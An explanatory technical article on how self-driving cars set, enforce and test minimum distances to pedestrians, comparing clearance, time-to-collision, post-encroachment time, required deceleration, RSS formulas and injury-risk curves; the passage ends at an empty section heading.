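# Safety margins around pedestrians in self-driving cars: setting, enforcing and testing minimum distances

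## What a safety margin is and where it acts in a self-driving car

Software controls the steering, acceleration and braking of a self-driving car. Because the car shares the street with pedestrians, its developers need a rule for how close it may come to them. The safety margin is the distance or time the car keeps in reserve, beyond what it needs to avoid contact if all goes as predicted. Suppose the car passes a pedestrian with a metre to spare. If every prediction were exact, a centimetre would be enough. The other 99 cm are there in case she steps sideways, the sensors have misplaced her by half a metre, or the brakes take hold late.

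Developers often express the margin as a minimum distance. In the simplest version, no plan may bring the vehicle within 1 m of a pedestrian. The protection this rule gives depends on where in the software it acts and exactly how the distance is measured.

### From sensors to brakes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the work of an automated vehicle into sensing, planning and acting. Many designs treat prediction as a separate step between sensing and planning. When a woman is walking along the kerb, for example, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect her, and perception software turns the raw readings into a list entry such as "pedestrian, 20 m ahead, 2 m to the right, moving at 1.4 m/s". Prediction software estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. The planner then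 chooses a trajectory, which is a path plus the time at which the car reaches each point on it. Control software turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The chain repeats many times a second. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner from Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, that plans 3 s ahead in steps of 0.1 s and replans at every step. A distance rule in such a planner applies to 30 future moments in each plan, and the car drives only the first 0.1 s of the plan before a new one replaces it.

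A distance rule can be applied in several places. Perception software can enlarge the obstacle itself. *Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making* (2023) describes a car whose software added 25 cm to every obstacle more than 12 m away. Padding obstacles at every distance would have been safer, but the car could then have got stuck in places where a human driver can pass. Padding only distant obstacles made the car slow down before it reached them, which gave it time to establish their position and shape. Prediction software can similarly widen the area in which the pedestrian might be a second from now.

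In the planner, a minimum-distance rule limits which trajectories the planner can choose. A separate runtime check can then test the finished trajectory and reject it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such an arrangement, in which a learned model fuses the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, and a separate onboard validation layer then verifies them. It does not specify which distances, if any, the layer tests. By the control stage, the car has few options left; it can still brake in an emergency, but only within the remaining distance.

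Margins from different stages add up. If a team pads a pedestrian's outline by 25 cm and then requires the car to stay 1 m from the padded outline, the car must stay 1.25 m from the pedestrian. An engineer who looks only at the planner will miss the extra 25 cm.

### What the metre measures

Clearance is the shortest gap between the outline of the vehicle and the outline of a person or object. The distance between their centres overstates this gap by an amount that depends on direction, so the same centre distance can describe a comfortable pass or a near miss. For example, a car is 4.8 m long and 1.9 m wide, a pedestrian's body fills a circle of 0.3 m radius, and their centres are 3 m apart. If the pedestrian is standing beside the car, the clearance is 3 − 0.95 − 0.3 = 1.75 m. If she is standing in front of the bumper, it is 3 − 2.4 − 0.3 = 0.3 m. Centre distance is still tempting to use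 because it is quick to calculate and changes smoothly as the car moves, which suits the optimisation software inside many planners.

Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner uses a centre-to-centre buffer of 3 m, which they concede "undercovers long vehicles". The bumper of any vehicle longer than 6 m is more than 3 m from the vehicle's centre, so a pedestrian could be touching it without violating the buffer. Their separate scoring software measures from corner to corner, which is better but, read literally, still doesn't measure clearance. Someone standing 0.4 m from the middle of a car's long side is about 2 m from its nearest corner.

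Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Based Multimodal Sensor Data Fusion with Vision Language Models*, measure clearance between vehicles rather than around pedestrians. Their "minimum clearance distance" is the distance between the vehicles' predicted positions, which are points. They count a collision when two points come within 5 m, so two cars passing safely in neighbouring lanes, perhaps 3.5 m apart, would count as a crash. Yet their system's average minimum clearance on rainy nights is 1.09 m. If the points are vehicle centres, two cars of ordinary width would overlap at that distance, so the low figure is closer to a sign of danger than to the sign of caution that Yang and colleagues take it to be.

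Distance can be measured between outlines. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) wraps the vehicle's footprint in a slightly larger shape to recover the smoothness. The larger shape errs on the side of leaving too much room.

### Strict or negotiable, fixed or growing with speed

A developer can set a 1 m margin around pedestrians as a hard constraint or a soft cost. Under a hard constraint, the planner rejects every plan that brings the car closer than 1 m. Under a soft cost, the planner adds a penalty to any such plan and weighs it against other aims, such as progress and comfort. According to *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a hard constraint is a yes-or-no test under which all violations are equivalent, while a soft cost increases with the size of the violation.

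The difference between a hard constraint and a soft penalty matters most when a pedestrian steps out so close that no plan can keep the one-metre margin. Passing her at 0.9 m and hitting her both violate the hard constraint, so the constraint doesn't favour the near miss. If the soft penalty is the square of the shortfall in metres, passing at 0.9 m incurs 0.1² = 0.01 and contact incurs 1² = 1, so the penalty strongly favours the near miss. The drawback is that small intrusions add very little penalty, so a planner with a badly chosen weight may routinely give up 10 cm of the margin for a slightly smoother ride.

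Developers combine hard and soft constraints. *DRIVE* (2025) sets a minimum distance to the vehicle in front as a hard constraint, alongside softer ones learned from human driving. Hajieghrary and colleagues treat only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed as hard constraints. Collision avoidance is soft in their planner, although its penalty weight is 100 million, compared with 100,000 for traffic rules, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. They acknowledge that these weights bias the planner towards safety without guaranteeing it, since a large enough gain in comfort or efficiency can still outweigh a small safety violation. In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the planner relaxed its collision term on about 2.5% of steps. These were intrusions into the 3 m buffer, not necessarily crashes.

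Whether the limit is strict does not depend on whether it changes with speed. A fixed threshold has the same value in all situations, so it leaves less time to correct a mistake at higher speeds. A car covers a 1 m clearance in about 0.7 s at 5 km/h, but in 0.1 s at 36 km/h.

The rule catalogue that Hajieghrary and colleagues use for scoring contains both fixed and speed-dependent margins. Its collision-avoidance limit for pedestrians and cyclists is 0.625 m at any speed. Its limit for passing a cyclist is 1.5 m plus 5 cm for each metre per second of speed, with the total then increased by a quarter, which gives 2.5 m at 36 km/h and 3.1 m at 72 km/h. The catalogue has no matching rule for passing a pedestrian, and it is hard to see why someone walking at the roadside should need less allowance for speed than someone cycling there. The pedestrian rule of Xiao and colleagues combines a fixed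 distance with a part that grows with speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go further in their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, deriving minimum distances from stated assumptions about response and braking.

### The 1 m rule and what it takes for granted

The simplest combination is a hard constraint with a fixed threshold, measured between outlines. For example, no plan may bring the vehicle within 1 m of a pedestrian, a figure used here for illustration and not taken from any law or standard. Xiao and colleagues point out that a car that satisfies its clearance rules at all times cannot collide, although breaking such a rule need not lead to a collision. The rule would therefore prevent collisions if the car's real motion always satisfied it. The planner can enforce only a weaker version, because it works with estimates. The pedestrian is safe only if four further conditions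 hold.

1. The software has detected her. The planner tests its plans against the pedestrians on its list. Someone hidden behind a parked van is not on the list and therefore restricts no plan at all.

2. It has located her correctly. If the sensors place her 0.6 m further from the car than she really is, a plan with a calculated clearance of 1 m leaves 0.4 m.

3. It has predicted her correctly. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s she can use up the whole metre in about 0.7 s. The planner of Hajieghrary and colleagues assumes that everyone keeps the same speed and direction for the full 3 s of the plan, and in that time a pedestrian who turns towards the road can end up more than 4 m from her predicted position.

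4. The vehicle can still act. With an illustrative response time of 0.5 s (the delay between a hazard becoming detectable and the brakes taking effect), a car at 36 km/h travels 5 m before it even begins to slow. If she steps out 4 m ahead, braking cannot save the metre.

Tests can make these conditions easy to overlook. The simulator in the Torc study gave the planner the true position of every road user and left out sensing errors and delays in steering and braking. This guaranteed detection, location and the ability to act on time, so only the fourth condition, prediction, could fail. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with real hardware and vehicles.

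### Why developers want written rules

Even a rule with many conditions is easier to inspect than a model that has learned to drive from millions of examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a system developed through data lacks transparency, and that if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, people need to know why. They also doubt that mileage alone could show that a system is safe. By their estimate, it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to support a claim of one fatality per billion hours, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Anyone can check a written limit sooner, by calculating the clearance along a planned trajectory and comparing it with a stated minimum such as 1 m.

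The same applies to inquiries after an incident. Hajieghrary and colleagues want an engineer to be able to tell which rule the planner relaxed and by how much, so their planner records a figure for each rule in every cycle. They note that learned planners expose little of this structure. Waymo makes a related argument for its own mixed design, in which the learned model must also output explicit objects and road features that other software can check. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that relying on a single "end-to-end" AI system, one model from sensor data to driving, introduces risks. He is not a neutral source, since Waymo competes with companies that use such systems, but the argument about checking does not depend on his word.

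Developers can also repair a readable rule. *Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making* describes a car that had to identify which people were about to cross in front of it. Its developers wrote a rule to ignore any pedestrian on course to "collide with the area under the AV". The first version of that area made the car ignore a pedestrian it should have reacted to, so the developers studied the case and shrank the area. The car then braked needlessly for someone else, so they extended the area at the sides. They could have retrained a learned policy on more examples, but it would have had no single line to correct.

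However, an audit of the records can only check how the planner treated the pedestrians on its list. If the perception software, which is usually a learned model itself, left someone off the list, the records will show a metre of clearance kept throughout, even if the car passed closer to that person.

### Malfunctions and unsafe decisions

The car ignored the pedestrian because its software followed bad logic that the developers had written, not because any part had broken. Safety engineers distinguish this problem from a malfunction, and different standards cover the two. ISO (2022), the international standards body, assigns hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed brake controller or a software bug, to its ISO 26262 series. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from such faults. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers "safety of the intended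 functionality", which concerns systems that are free of those faults but behave dangerously because they perceive their surroundings badly or because their decision-making leads to unexpected behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the decision-making part of this problem "nominal safety", and observe that even the most functionally safe vehicle can still crash because of bad logic in its code.

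ISO 21448 divides such weaknesses into insufficiencies of specification and insufficiencies of performance, and either can undermine the 1 m rule. If 1 m is too little at 50 km/h, the specification is insufficient, and a car that obeys it perfectly is still dangerous. Even with an adequate rule, a detector that fails to pick out a person in dark clothing is an insufficiency of performance. A dead camera would instead be a malfunction, which a spare camera or a safe stop can address. Spare hardware does not correct a badly chosen distance, because every working copy of the software will apply the same one.

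## Choosing what to limit: distance, time or severity of impact

The 1 m rule limits distance. A developer could instead limit time, for example by keeping the car at least two seconds from contact with anyone, or limit severity by capping the speed at which the car could hit someone. Distance is the easiest to start with, because traffic laws and driving manuals already state it in metres or feet.

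### Where the fixed distances come from

In Britain, a driver passing a pedestrian who is walking in the road should leave at least 2 m and keep to a low speed. This guidance is in Rule 163 of The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, which also recommends 1.5 m for cyclists at speeds of up to 30 mph (48 km/h) and more space at higher speeds. A driver who can't leave that much room should wait behind. These are recommendations, not legal duties, which the Code marks with "MUST" and the name of the statute. The figures date from 29 January 2022, when the government revised the Code.

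The 2 m distance applies to people walking in the road, for example where there is no pavement. A car in a narrow street can hardly keep 2 m from everyone on the pavement as well, so a developer has to find a figure for people on the pavement from another source.

American passing laws mostly protect cyclists. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, counted 35 states and the District of Columbia with a minimum passing distance of 3 feet (0.91 m) or more as of September 2021. In South Dakota the minimum rises from 3 to 6 feet where the speed limit is above 35 mph. New Jersey's law also covers pedestrians. A driver who cannot change lanes must leave at least 4 feet (1.22 m). If that is also impossible, the driver must slow to 25 mph (40 km/h) or a lower posted limit, be prepared to stop, and pass only if doing so endangers nobody.

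There is little evidence that these distances prevent crashes. NHTSA cites an analysis of 18,534 cyclist deaths that found no significant effect of passing laws, and another study in which crashes fell only temporarily. These results may reflect drivers' behavior more than the distances themselves. In Baltimore, researchers found low compliance and almost no enforcement, whereas a self-driving car would keep to the limit every time. NHTSA also notes that no study of these laws has examined how fast drivers were going as they passed, so a developer can't use the research to judge whether 3 feet is enough at a given speed.

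Observed passing distances are no better as a guide. Drivers in Michigan left cyclists more room in cities with a 5-foot law than in places with a 3-foot law or none, but they also left more on wide roads and roads with paved shoulders, so the distance partly reflects the space available. A developer who uses these measurements for pedestrians also assumes that drivers treat pedestrians and cyclists alike.

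Another kind of fixed distance comes from research on personal space. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, note that most work on comfort around mobile robots relies on the anthropologist Edward Hall's classification of the distances people keep from each other when socialising. Jafari and colleagues think using distance alone may be acceptable between pedestrians walking at similar speeds of 1 to 1.5 m/s, but not for machines with a wider range of speeds. Their robot had a top speed of 2 m/s, and a car in town moves several times faster.

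### The same clearance at two speeds

Suppose a car is about to pass a pedestrian standing 1 m to the side of its path. She steps out at 1.5 m/s and enters the path 0.67 s later. With the illustrative response time of 0.5 s, the car has 0.17 s left to brake. Braking at 6 m/s² for that long reduces its speed by 1 m/s, or 3.6 km/h. If the car reaches her just as she enters its path, a car travelling at 50 km/h hits her at about 46 km/h, and one travelling at 10 km/h hits her at about 6 km/h. In both cases the clearance was 1 m and the car complied with the rule until she moved.

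In general, for a car at speed v passing at clearance c,

impact speed = v − a × (c/w − r)

where w is her walking speed, a the braking and r the response time. If the result is negative, the car stops in time. If c/w is less than r, the car hits her without having slowed at all. The table applies the formula to some of the legal distances.

| Clearance | Time until she is in the path | Impact from 10 km/h | Impact from 30 km/h | Impact from 50 km/h |
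|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 m (3 feet) | 0.61 s | 8 km/h | 28 km/h | 48 km/h |
| 1 m | 0.67 s | 6 km/h | 26 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 1.22 m (4 feet) | 0.81 s | 3 km/h | 23 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 1.00 s | none | 19 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 2 m | 1.33 s | none | 12 km/h | 32 km/h |

At 50 km/h, doubling the clearance from 1 m to 2 m cuts the impact speed by 14 km/h. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts it by 20 km/h and needs no extra road width. The British pairing of 2 m with a low speed seems sensible on these numbers, since a car passing at 2 m and no more than 18 km/h would stop before a pedestrian stepping out entered its path. At 50 km/h, the car would need 4.2 m of clearance to do the same, which is more than most streets allow.

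Higher speed also makes a collision more likely. At 10 km/h the front of the car hits her only if it is between 1.8 and 2.0 m short of her when she steps out, a range of about 26 cm. If the car is closer, its front passes before she reaches its path, and if it is further away, it stops in time. At 50 km/h the range is about 13 m, from 9.2 to 22.3 m, assuming the car is 1.9 m wide and she keeps walking.

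### What each impact would do to her

In 2024, traffic crashes killed 7,080 pedestrians in the United States and injured more than 71,000, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety*. Injury-risk curves relate such outcomes to speed by giving the probability of an injury of some severity at each impact speed. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted three of them to 202 recent crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They graded each person by their worst injury, on a scale from 0 to 6 on which 3 is serious. For a pedestrian and vehicle with the average characteristics of the sample,

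probability of serious or fatal injury = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091 × (v − 42.79)))

where v is now the impact speed in km/h. The curves for moderate and fatal injury have the same form with different constants. Together they give these risks for the two impacts.

| Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 9% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 46 km/h | 72% | 46% | 5% |

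The percentages are less certain than they look. Crash databases over-represent severe crashes, so Monfort and Mueller weighted theirs to match national figures. In the published version of their paper, which Glantz (2026) sent to California officials in *Vehicle Weight Safety Study*, 113 of the 202 pedestrians (56%) had serious injuries or worse before weighting. After weighting, the share is about a quarter, so the result depends heavily on the weights.

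Each extra km/h raises the odds of serious injury by about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 13%. Over the 40 km/h between the two impacts, that interval corresponds to multiplying the odds by 15 to 133. The estimated 2% risk at 6 km/h is the less certain of the two risks. Monfort and Mueller excluded impacts below 5 km/h, and half of their crashes happened at between 19 and 61 km/h, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape they assumed for the curve.

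The impact speed at which the risk of death reaches 10% differs between curves. It is 50 km/h in Monfort and Mueller's, 56 km/h in German data, and 39 km/h in an older American estimate, which Tefft published in 2013 using crashes from the 1990s. On Tefft's curve, the 46 km/h impact carries a risk of death between 10% and 25%, at least double the 5% above.

Part of the difference from Germany comes from the vehicles. In IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, Monfort points out that most passenger vehicles on American roads are now SUVs or pickups. A tall front end strikes the torso and tends to throw the person forward, where the vehicle may run them over. At 46 km/h, the formula gives a 35% risk of serious injury for the front-end height of the median car in the sample and 71% for that of the median pickup. A developer should therefore use the figures for the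 vehicle the software will drive.

A severity limit starts from an acceptable impact speed and works back to the speed at which the car may pass a pedestrian. Road safety researchers often treat a 10% risk of serious injury as the boundary of a safe impact speed, and Monfort and Mueller's curve reaches that risk at 24 km/h. If the car loses 3.6 km/h before reaching someone who steps out from 1 m away, it may pass at no more than about 28 km/h. With 2 m of clearance, the maximum is 42 km/h.

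Most people standing at the kerb never step out, and drivers routinely pass them at 50 km/h with a metre to spare. A car that slowed to 28 km/h for every one of them would travel very slowly along any busy street. This is a fair objection to applying the limit to everyone regardless of what they are doing. But it doesn't justify the fixed one-metre margin, which permits the 46 km/h impact whether the pedestrian is reading her phone with her back to the road or leaning out to look for a gap.

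### Time to collision

The most widely used alternative to distance is time to collision (TTC), the time until contact if both parties continue their present motion. For a car heading straight at someone,

TTC = d / u

where d is the clearance and u the speed at which it is shrinking. If the clearance is not shrinking, or the two paths never meet, TTC is infinite.

*VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) reports that automated vehicles typically trigger emergency braking when TTC falls below 1.5 to 2.0 s, or when the distance falls to between 10 and 15 m. Researchers who only want to know which road users deserve attention use a higher threshold, such as the 3 s in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026).

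At a given distance, TTC gets shorter as the car goes faster, so it corrects the most obvious fault of a fixed distance, but only partly, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the base values, a car travelling at 10 km/h one second from contact is 2.8 m away and can stop in time. At 50 km/h, it is 13.9 m away and hits the pedestrian at 38 km/h.

A worse problem is that TTC gives no warning about the pedestrian at the kerb. While she stands there, she and the car are not on a collision course, so her TTC is infinite. When she steps out in front of the car, which is travelling at 50 km/h, her TTC drops immediately to 0.67 s. A planner with a 1.5 s threshold would not respond until it was too late to do much. A planner that limited only TTC could also pass her with a clearance of 5 cm.

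Jafari and colleagues use a variant of time to collision (TTC) called projected TTC, which divides the distance between two parties by the rate at which that distance is shrinking, whether or not their paths meet. A car passing a stationary pedestrian gets closer until it draws level, so the projected value is finite. If both are treated as points, the lowest value during the pass is 2c/v, where c is the sideways distance and v is the car's speed. Projected TTC therefore distinguishes a slow pass from a fast one at the same distance: at 1 m, its minimum is 0.72 s for a car at 10 km/h and 0.14 s at 50 km/h.

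Limiting projected time to collision (TTC) causes false alarms. At 50 km/h, anyone within about 10 m of the car's path brings projected TTC below 1.5 s at some point, which includes nearly everyone on both pavements. Jafari and colleagues found that the limit improved safety measures for a slow robot meeting one person at a time in a corridor. Conditions on a high street are very different, and a car would need a much lower threshold or some other way to ignore people who are staying where they are.

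### Post-encroachment time and required deceleration

Post-encroachment time (PET) measures how narrowly two road users missed each other. If the pedestrian leaves a spot at time t₁ and the car reaches the same spot at time t₂, then

PET = t₂ − t₁

A post-encroachment time (PET) of 0.5 s means the car reached the point where their paths crossed half a second after the pedestrian had left it. The cut-off for a near miss varies between studies, from about 1 s to 5 s. PET uses actual times and doesn't assume constant speed, so it works well for reviewing recorded drives. But as Pu and colleagues point out, it can be measured only after the event. A planner can predict a PET for each trajectory, but the figure is only as good as the prediction.

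Post-encroachment time (PET) is undefined if the pedestrian stops at the kerb or turns back, however close the car came. It also doesn't reflect what would happen if someone made a small mistake. With a PET of 1 s, a car travelling at 10 km/h is 2.8 m away when the pedestrian clears its path, and a car at 50 km/h is 13.9 m away. If the pedestrian stumbled on their last step, only the slower car could stop before reaching them.

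Required deceleration is the constant braking the car would need to avoid contact. For someone standing in its path at distance d,

required deceleration = v² / (2d)

At 50 km/h and 20 m, the formula gives a required deceleration of 4.8 m/s², which is below the illustrative 6 m/s². But the formula assumes that the brakes take hold at once. During a response time of 0.5 s the car covers 6.9 m, which leaves 13.1 m for braking and raises the requirement to 7.4 m/s². Whether the plan passes therefore depends on whether the developer subtracts the response distance from d.

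The limit on required braking can be chosen in several ways. Pu and colleagues brake in four stages, from 0.2 g (2 m/s²), which they describe as barely noticeable to passengers, through 0.4 g and 0.7 g to 1.0 g, which assumes ideal grip. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the required braking with that of human drivers. For a car cutting in ahead, it classes a test case as high-risk if fewer than 1% of drivers in its data braked that hard, and as infeasible if none did. Human percentiles are suitable for grading test cases, but they describe how drivers behaved, not what the brakes can do. Braking at 5 m/s² may be rare among drivers yet easy for the car on a dry road and impossible on ice.

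Like TTC, required deceleration only covers people who the software predicts will be in the car's way, so it is zero for the pedestrian at the kerb.

### Measures made for pedestrians

Most of these measures were first developed for vehicles, but Gamerdinger and colleagues designed one for pedestrians, who, unlike vehicles, can jump sideways. They draw a roughly circular area around each pedestrian, shifted slightly forwards, that contains everywhere she could be within the prediction period at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s. If this area overlaps the area the vehicle could occupy, the software treats her as critical, meaning that the car has to take account of her to stay safe. Anyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance also counts as critical.

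The fast walk of 2.8 m/s is a much harsher assumption than the 1.5 m/s of the worked example. The pedestrian covers the metre in 0.36 s, before the brakes take effect, so the car hits her at full speed.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the new measure on simulated traffic. TTC with a 3 s threshold detected only 3% of the pedestrians they had labelled critical, with almost no false alarms. The RSS model's distances detected 28%, but about four in ten of the alarms were false. The new measure detected 45% with few false alarms.

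The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because one of the two methods that produced the labels also draws a circle around the pedestrian and checks for overlap. The labelling circle also depends on her current speed, which, taken literally, gives a person standing still a circle of zero size. The pedestrian at the kerb could then go unlabelled, and a measure would not be penalised for missing her. Despite these problems, TTC's 3% is too low for any reasonable set of labels, but even the best of these hand-built measures missed more than half of the people it was supposed to find.

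### Margins that depend on the person

A child may run into the road without looking, and an older person may take longer to cross and suffer worse injuries in the same impact. These risks may justify giving both more room, as Pu and colleagues do. Their controller multiplies its braking distances by 1.4 for children and 1.2 for people it takes to be seniors, so it starts heavy braking 9.35 m from an adult, 13.1 m from a child and 11.2 m from a senior. In simulation, this reduced conflicts by 60% for children and 54.5% for seniors compared with using the same distances for everyone. Braking earlier for everyone might have achieved the same reduction, so the result is better evidence for longer distances than for adjusting them by age.

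One multiplier also covers quite different problems. If a developer widens the 1 m clearance to 1.4 m for a child, and the child runs out at 3 m/s, the child is in the path after 0.47 s, before the car has begun to brake. Matching the 0.67 s that the walking adult allowed would take a clearance of 2 m, and even with that much time, a car travelling at 50 km/h hit the adult at 46 km/h. Slowing down helps far more. Similarly, under Rule 205 of *The Official Highway Code*, drivers should choose a speed suitable for the conditions because children in particular may step out unexpectedly, but the rule does not prescribe a wider gap.

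A slow pedestrian is less likely to dart out but stays in the road for longer. Someone walking at 0.9 m/s takes 2.8 s to clear the path of a 1.9 m wide car, compared with 1.7 s at 1.5 m/s, so she needs a longer time gap more than extra space at the side. If she is older, she may also need a lower limit on impact speed. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 70-year-old a 65% risk of serious injury at 46 km/h, compared with 46% at the sample's average age of 42, and the speed that carries a 10% risk falls from 24 to about 15 km/h. The formula cannot be used for children, because Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16 and a child's height changes where the vehicle strikes the body.

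All of this requires the car to distinguish between types of pedestrian. Pu and colleagues note that major driving datasets, including Waymo's and nuScenes, have no age labels, so developers cannot simply train an age detector on them. Their system uses a vision-language model, a type of AI that describes images in words, to estimate age from a single camera frame. A second model then estimates age group and intention together. Build is an unreliable clue to age because a short adult can look like a child from a distance, and only the head of a child behind a parked car may be visible.

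Predicting intention causes more trouble in this design than estimating age. If the model predicts that a pedestrian will yield, the car stays under its normal control and the age-based braking never starts, so a child wrongly predicted to yield gets no extra margin. The model predicted intention correctly in 92.3% of 112 simulated encounters and in 21 of 24 real ones (87.5%). It also runs too late to provide the full margin. The gentlest braking for a child is meant to begin 26 m away, but the software doesn't run the model until the car is within 15 m.

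Mistaking a child for an adult removes protection the child needs, whereas the opposite mistake delays the passengers by a few seconds. It therefore makes sense to give every pedestrian the child's margin until the software has good evidence that they are an adult. If that evidence often comes late, the wider margin becomes the normal one in practice, and the developer should account for the lower speeds from the start.

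### Matching the measure to the hazard

A planner should usually apply several of these limits at once, because they fail in different situations. The values below are starting points from the sources and calculations above.

| Hazard | What to limit | Starting value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car overtakes someone walking in the road | Clearance and speed together | 2 m and a low speed (The Highway Code) | A sudden step towards a car that is going too fast for the gap |
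| Someone at the kerb may step out | Impact speed if she does | 24 km/h, for a 10% risk of serious injury | How likely she is to step out |
| Someone is walking steadily into the path | TTC | 1.5–2.0 s for emergency braking | Changes of pace or direction, and the severity of a collision |
| A pedestrian and the car use the same spot in turn | Predicted PET | 1–5 s, depending on the study | Encounters in which one of them stops or turns back |
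| Someone is already in the path | Required deceleration, with the response time included | 6 m/s² (illustrative) | People beside the path, and poor grip unless the limit allows for it |
| A child is near the road | Impact speed, assuming the child runs | No value from the adult injury curve | Children whom the software takes for adults |
| An older person is crossing slowly | Predicted PET, plus a lower impact speed | About 15 km/h at age 70, for a 10% risk of serious injury | People whose age the software misjudges |

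## Calculating the distance needed to stop

Whichever limit a developer chooses, the car can protect someone directly in its path only by steering around her or by stopping in time. The distance needed to stop has two parts. During the response time t, the car carries on at speed v and covers v·t. It then brakes at a constant rate b, which takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2b). The stopping distance is therefore

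d = v·t + v²/(2b)

The table uses the illustrative base values of 0.5 s and 6 m/s². For a wet road, it uses a braking rate of 4 m/s², which is also illustrative.

| Speed | Response | Braking, dry | Total, dry | Total, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.4 m | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 2.4 m |
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.8 m | 10.0 m | 12.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 16.1 m | 23.0 m | 31.1 m |
| 70 km/h | 9.7 m | 31.5 m | 41.2 m | 57.0 m |

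At these distances, the car stops with its bumper just touching the pedestrian. To keep the 1 m clearance, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 24 m. It can stop within 1 m only at speeds below about 5.7 km/h.

A planner often needs the reverse calculation, because it knows how much clear road it has and must choose a speed. Solving the formula for v gives

v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt

With 10 m of clear road, the car may drive at 30 km/h in the dry and 26 km/h in the wet.

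### When the brakes deliver less than planned

Suppose the software assumes a dry road but the road is wet. A car travelling at 50 km/h begins to respond 23 m from a pedestrian, as its rule requires, and hits her at 29 km/h.

Like rain, overheated or worn brakes, cold tyres and shallow tread can weaken braking, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) note in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. On a downhill road, gravity works against the brakes. A 10% gradient takes about 1 m/s² off the illustrative 6 m/s², which increases the stopping distance at 50 km/h to 26 m. In a bend, the tyres need some of their grip to hold the curve. If 6 m/s² is all the grip available, a car turning at 30 km/h on a 15 m radius uses 4.63 m/s² for the turn and at first has √(6² − 4.63²) = 3.8 m/s² left for braking. Cars turning at junctions often meet pedestrians on the crossing just after the bend.

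Koopman and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a car that always assumed the worst grip, because on flat, dry roads it would keep the distance suited to an icy hill. They propose dividing driving conditions into narrow categories, each with its own strict limits on braking and other values. Within a category, the developer can prove that a distance is sufficient. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the category correctly, since a mistake could lead to a collision like the 29 km/h impact described earlier.

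### The RSS distances

The simple formula assumes that whatever is ahead stays still, while the RSS model also covers road users who move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed RSS at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They based it on five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

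For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum distance lengthways is

d_long = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.3 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
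| b_min | Braking that the rear car will at least achieve afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking expected from the front car | 8 m/s² |

The example values come from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the logic of the model. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, in which it is accelerating when the front car starts to brake. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

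If a person is standing still in the road, the last term is zero and the formula gives the ordinary stopping distance with an allowance for acceleration. With the base values and a = 2 m/s², the car needs 25.7 m at 50 km/h, compared with 23.0 m if it holds its speed.

The sideways distance follows the same reasoning. Let road user 1 be on the left and road user 2 on the right, with sideways speeds v₁ and v₂ counted as positive towards the right. Then

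d_lat = μ + max(0, ρ·(v₁ + u₁)/2 + u₁²/(2·b_lat) − ρ·(v₂ + u₂)/2 + u₂²/(2·b_lat))

Here u₁ = v₁ + a_lat·ρ and u₂ = v₂ − a_lat·ρ are their sideways speeds at the end of the response time, if both have accelerated towards each other at the maximum rate a_lat. Each then brakes sideways at b_lat or more. The constant μ is the gap that must remain at the end, to allow for the small sideways wobble of any moving car.

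The RSS formula for sideways distance does not include forward speed, so it has the same weakness as the fixed 1 m rule. If the chosen parameters give a sideways distance of 1 m, RSS permits the 50 km/h pass that ended in a 46 km/h impact in the previous section.

### The proper response

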